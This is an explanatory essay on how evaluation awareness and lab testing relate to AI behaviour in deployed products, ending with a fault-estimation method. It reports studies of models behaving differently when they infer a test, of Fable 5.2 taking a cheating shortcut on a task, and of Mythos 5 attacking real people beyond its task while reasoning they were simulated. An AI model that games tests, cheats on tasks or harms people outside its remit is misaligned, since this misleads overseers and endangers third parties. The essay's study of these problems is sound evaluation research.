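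A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity for a link between the two. In 43% of the audit sessions, it found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the system card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a deployer can't tell whether the published results overstate or understate the model's safety.

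Lab tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a description of what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

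Another experiment found that a model behaved better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after peralice added a line saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the comparison uses a single task.

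The two seemingly contradictory results may be compatible, because peralice's line also gave a strong hint about what the test was measuring. Both experiments fit the idea that a model's behaviour depends more on what it infers the tester wants than on whether it detects a test. If so, one sentence in a prompt can change a safety score substantially, and deployers write thousands of sentences that labs never test.

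Deployers' own tests can contain similar clues, such as a customer called Test User with order number 12345. Replacing invented cases with real conversations stripped of personal details should help, as it did in OpenAI's replays.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take something real for a simulation. During a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, unconnected to the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so believing it was in a test doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar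 results with other companies' models, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

### What labs tell deployers

Deployers learn about a lab's tests mainly from system cards and release notes. In 2025, OpenAI published system cards for big launches but only release notes for smaller updates. It admitted that its notes for GPT-4o updates did not include enough information about the changes, and promised to describe the known limitations of future updates, even small ones.

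System cards are useful for comparing one model with the next on the same test, but less so for estimating how often customers will meet a problem, because labs choose many of the test prompts for their difficulty. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI's live experiments showed no similar result. The replay study suggests publishing forecasts of real rates before release and the measured rates afterwards. Deployers could then judge how far to trust a lab's predictions, although they would also need figures for API traffic.

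Companies that buy a finished agent may learn even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 agents mainly from public information, found that most of their developers share little about safety and evaluation. This doesn't show how much testing they did, since a developer may have tested thoroughly and published nothing. But a hospital choosing between two agents can't take unpublished results into account.

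### How well lab results predict performance in a product

General model quality carries over to specific products to some extent. In AlphaEval, Opus 4.6 had the highest score in all three products where the researchers tried more than one model. The legal chatbot Beagle+ also became more accurate when its developers moved to a newer model. So it makes sense for a deployer to start with models that do well on the lab's tests.

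The rest of the ranking is less dependable. In Claude Code, GPT-5.2 came last of six models, 11 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but in GitHub Copilot it came second of three, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A deployer that chose between these two models using results from one product could easily pick the wrong one for another product. In the Oxford study, a chatbot's exam scores barely predicted which medical scenarios its users would get wrong.

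The correlation of 0.91 between the forecasts from OpenAI's replays and the real rates is weaker support than it seems. Some kinds of bad behaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so a forecast that only gets this order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates would not change worked about as well overall. The replays also tested OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT, rather than an application built by another company.

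No published study appears to have run a lab's tests and a deployer's tests on the same product and compared the failures each found. AlphaEval ran the same tasks in different products, and OpenAI compared two of its own methods on its own product. Singapore's testers examined other companies' applications but didn't repeat the labs' tests on them. Individual cases and the differences between harnesses are good evidence that lab tests miss failures in deployers' products, but nobody has measured how many.

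A direct comparison would be feasible. A lab and a deployer could each test the same finished application without seeing the other's results, then match up their lists of faults. If they found *a* and *b* faults, and *m* were on both lists, a rough estimate of the total would be

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose the lab found 20 faults and the deployer 15, with three in common. Multiplying 20 by 15 and dividing by three gives an estimate of 100 faults in total, of which the two sides together had found 32. The formula assumes that finding a fault with one set of tests doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other. Labs and deployers look for different things, so the overlap could be small even if few faults remained, and the estimate would then be too high. Following the application for several months after release would show which faults both sides had missed.
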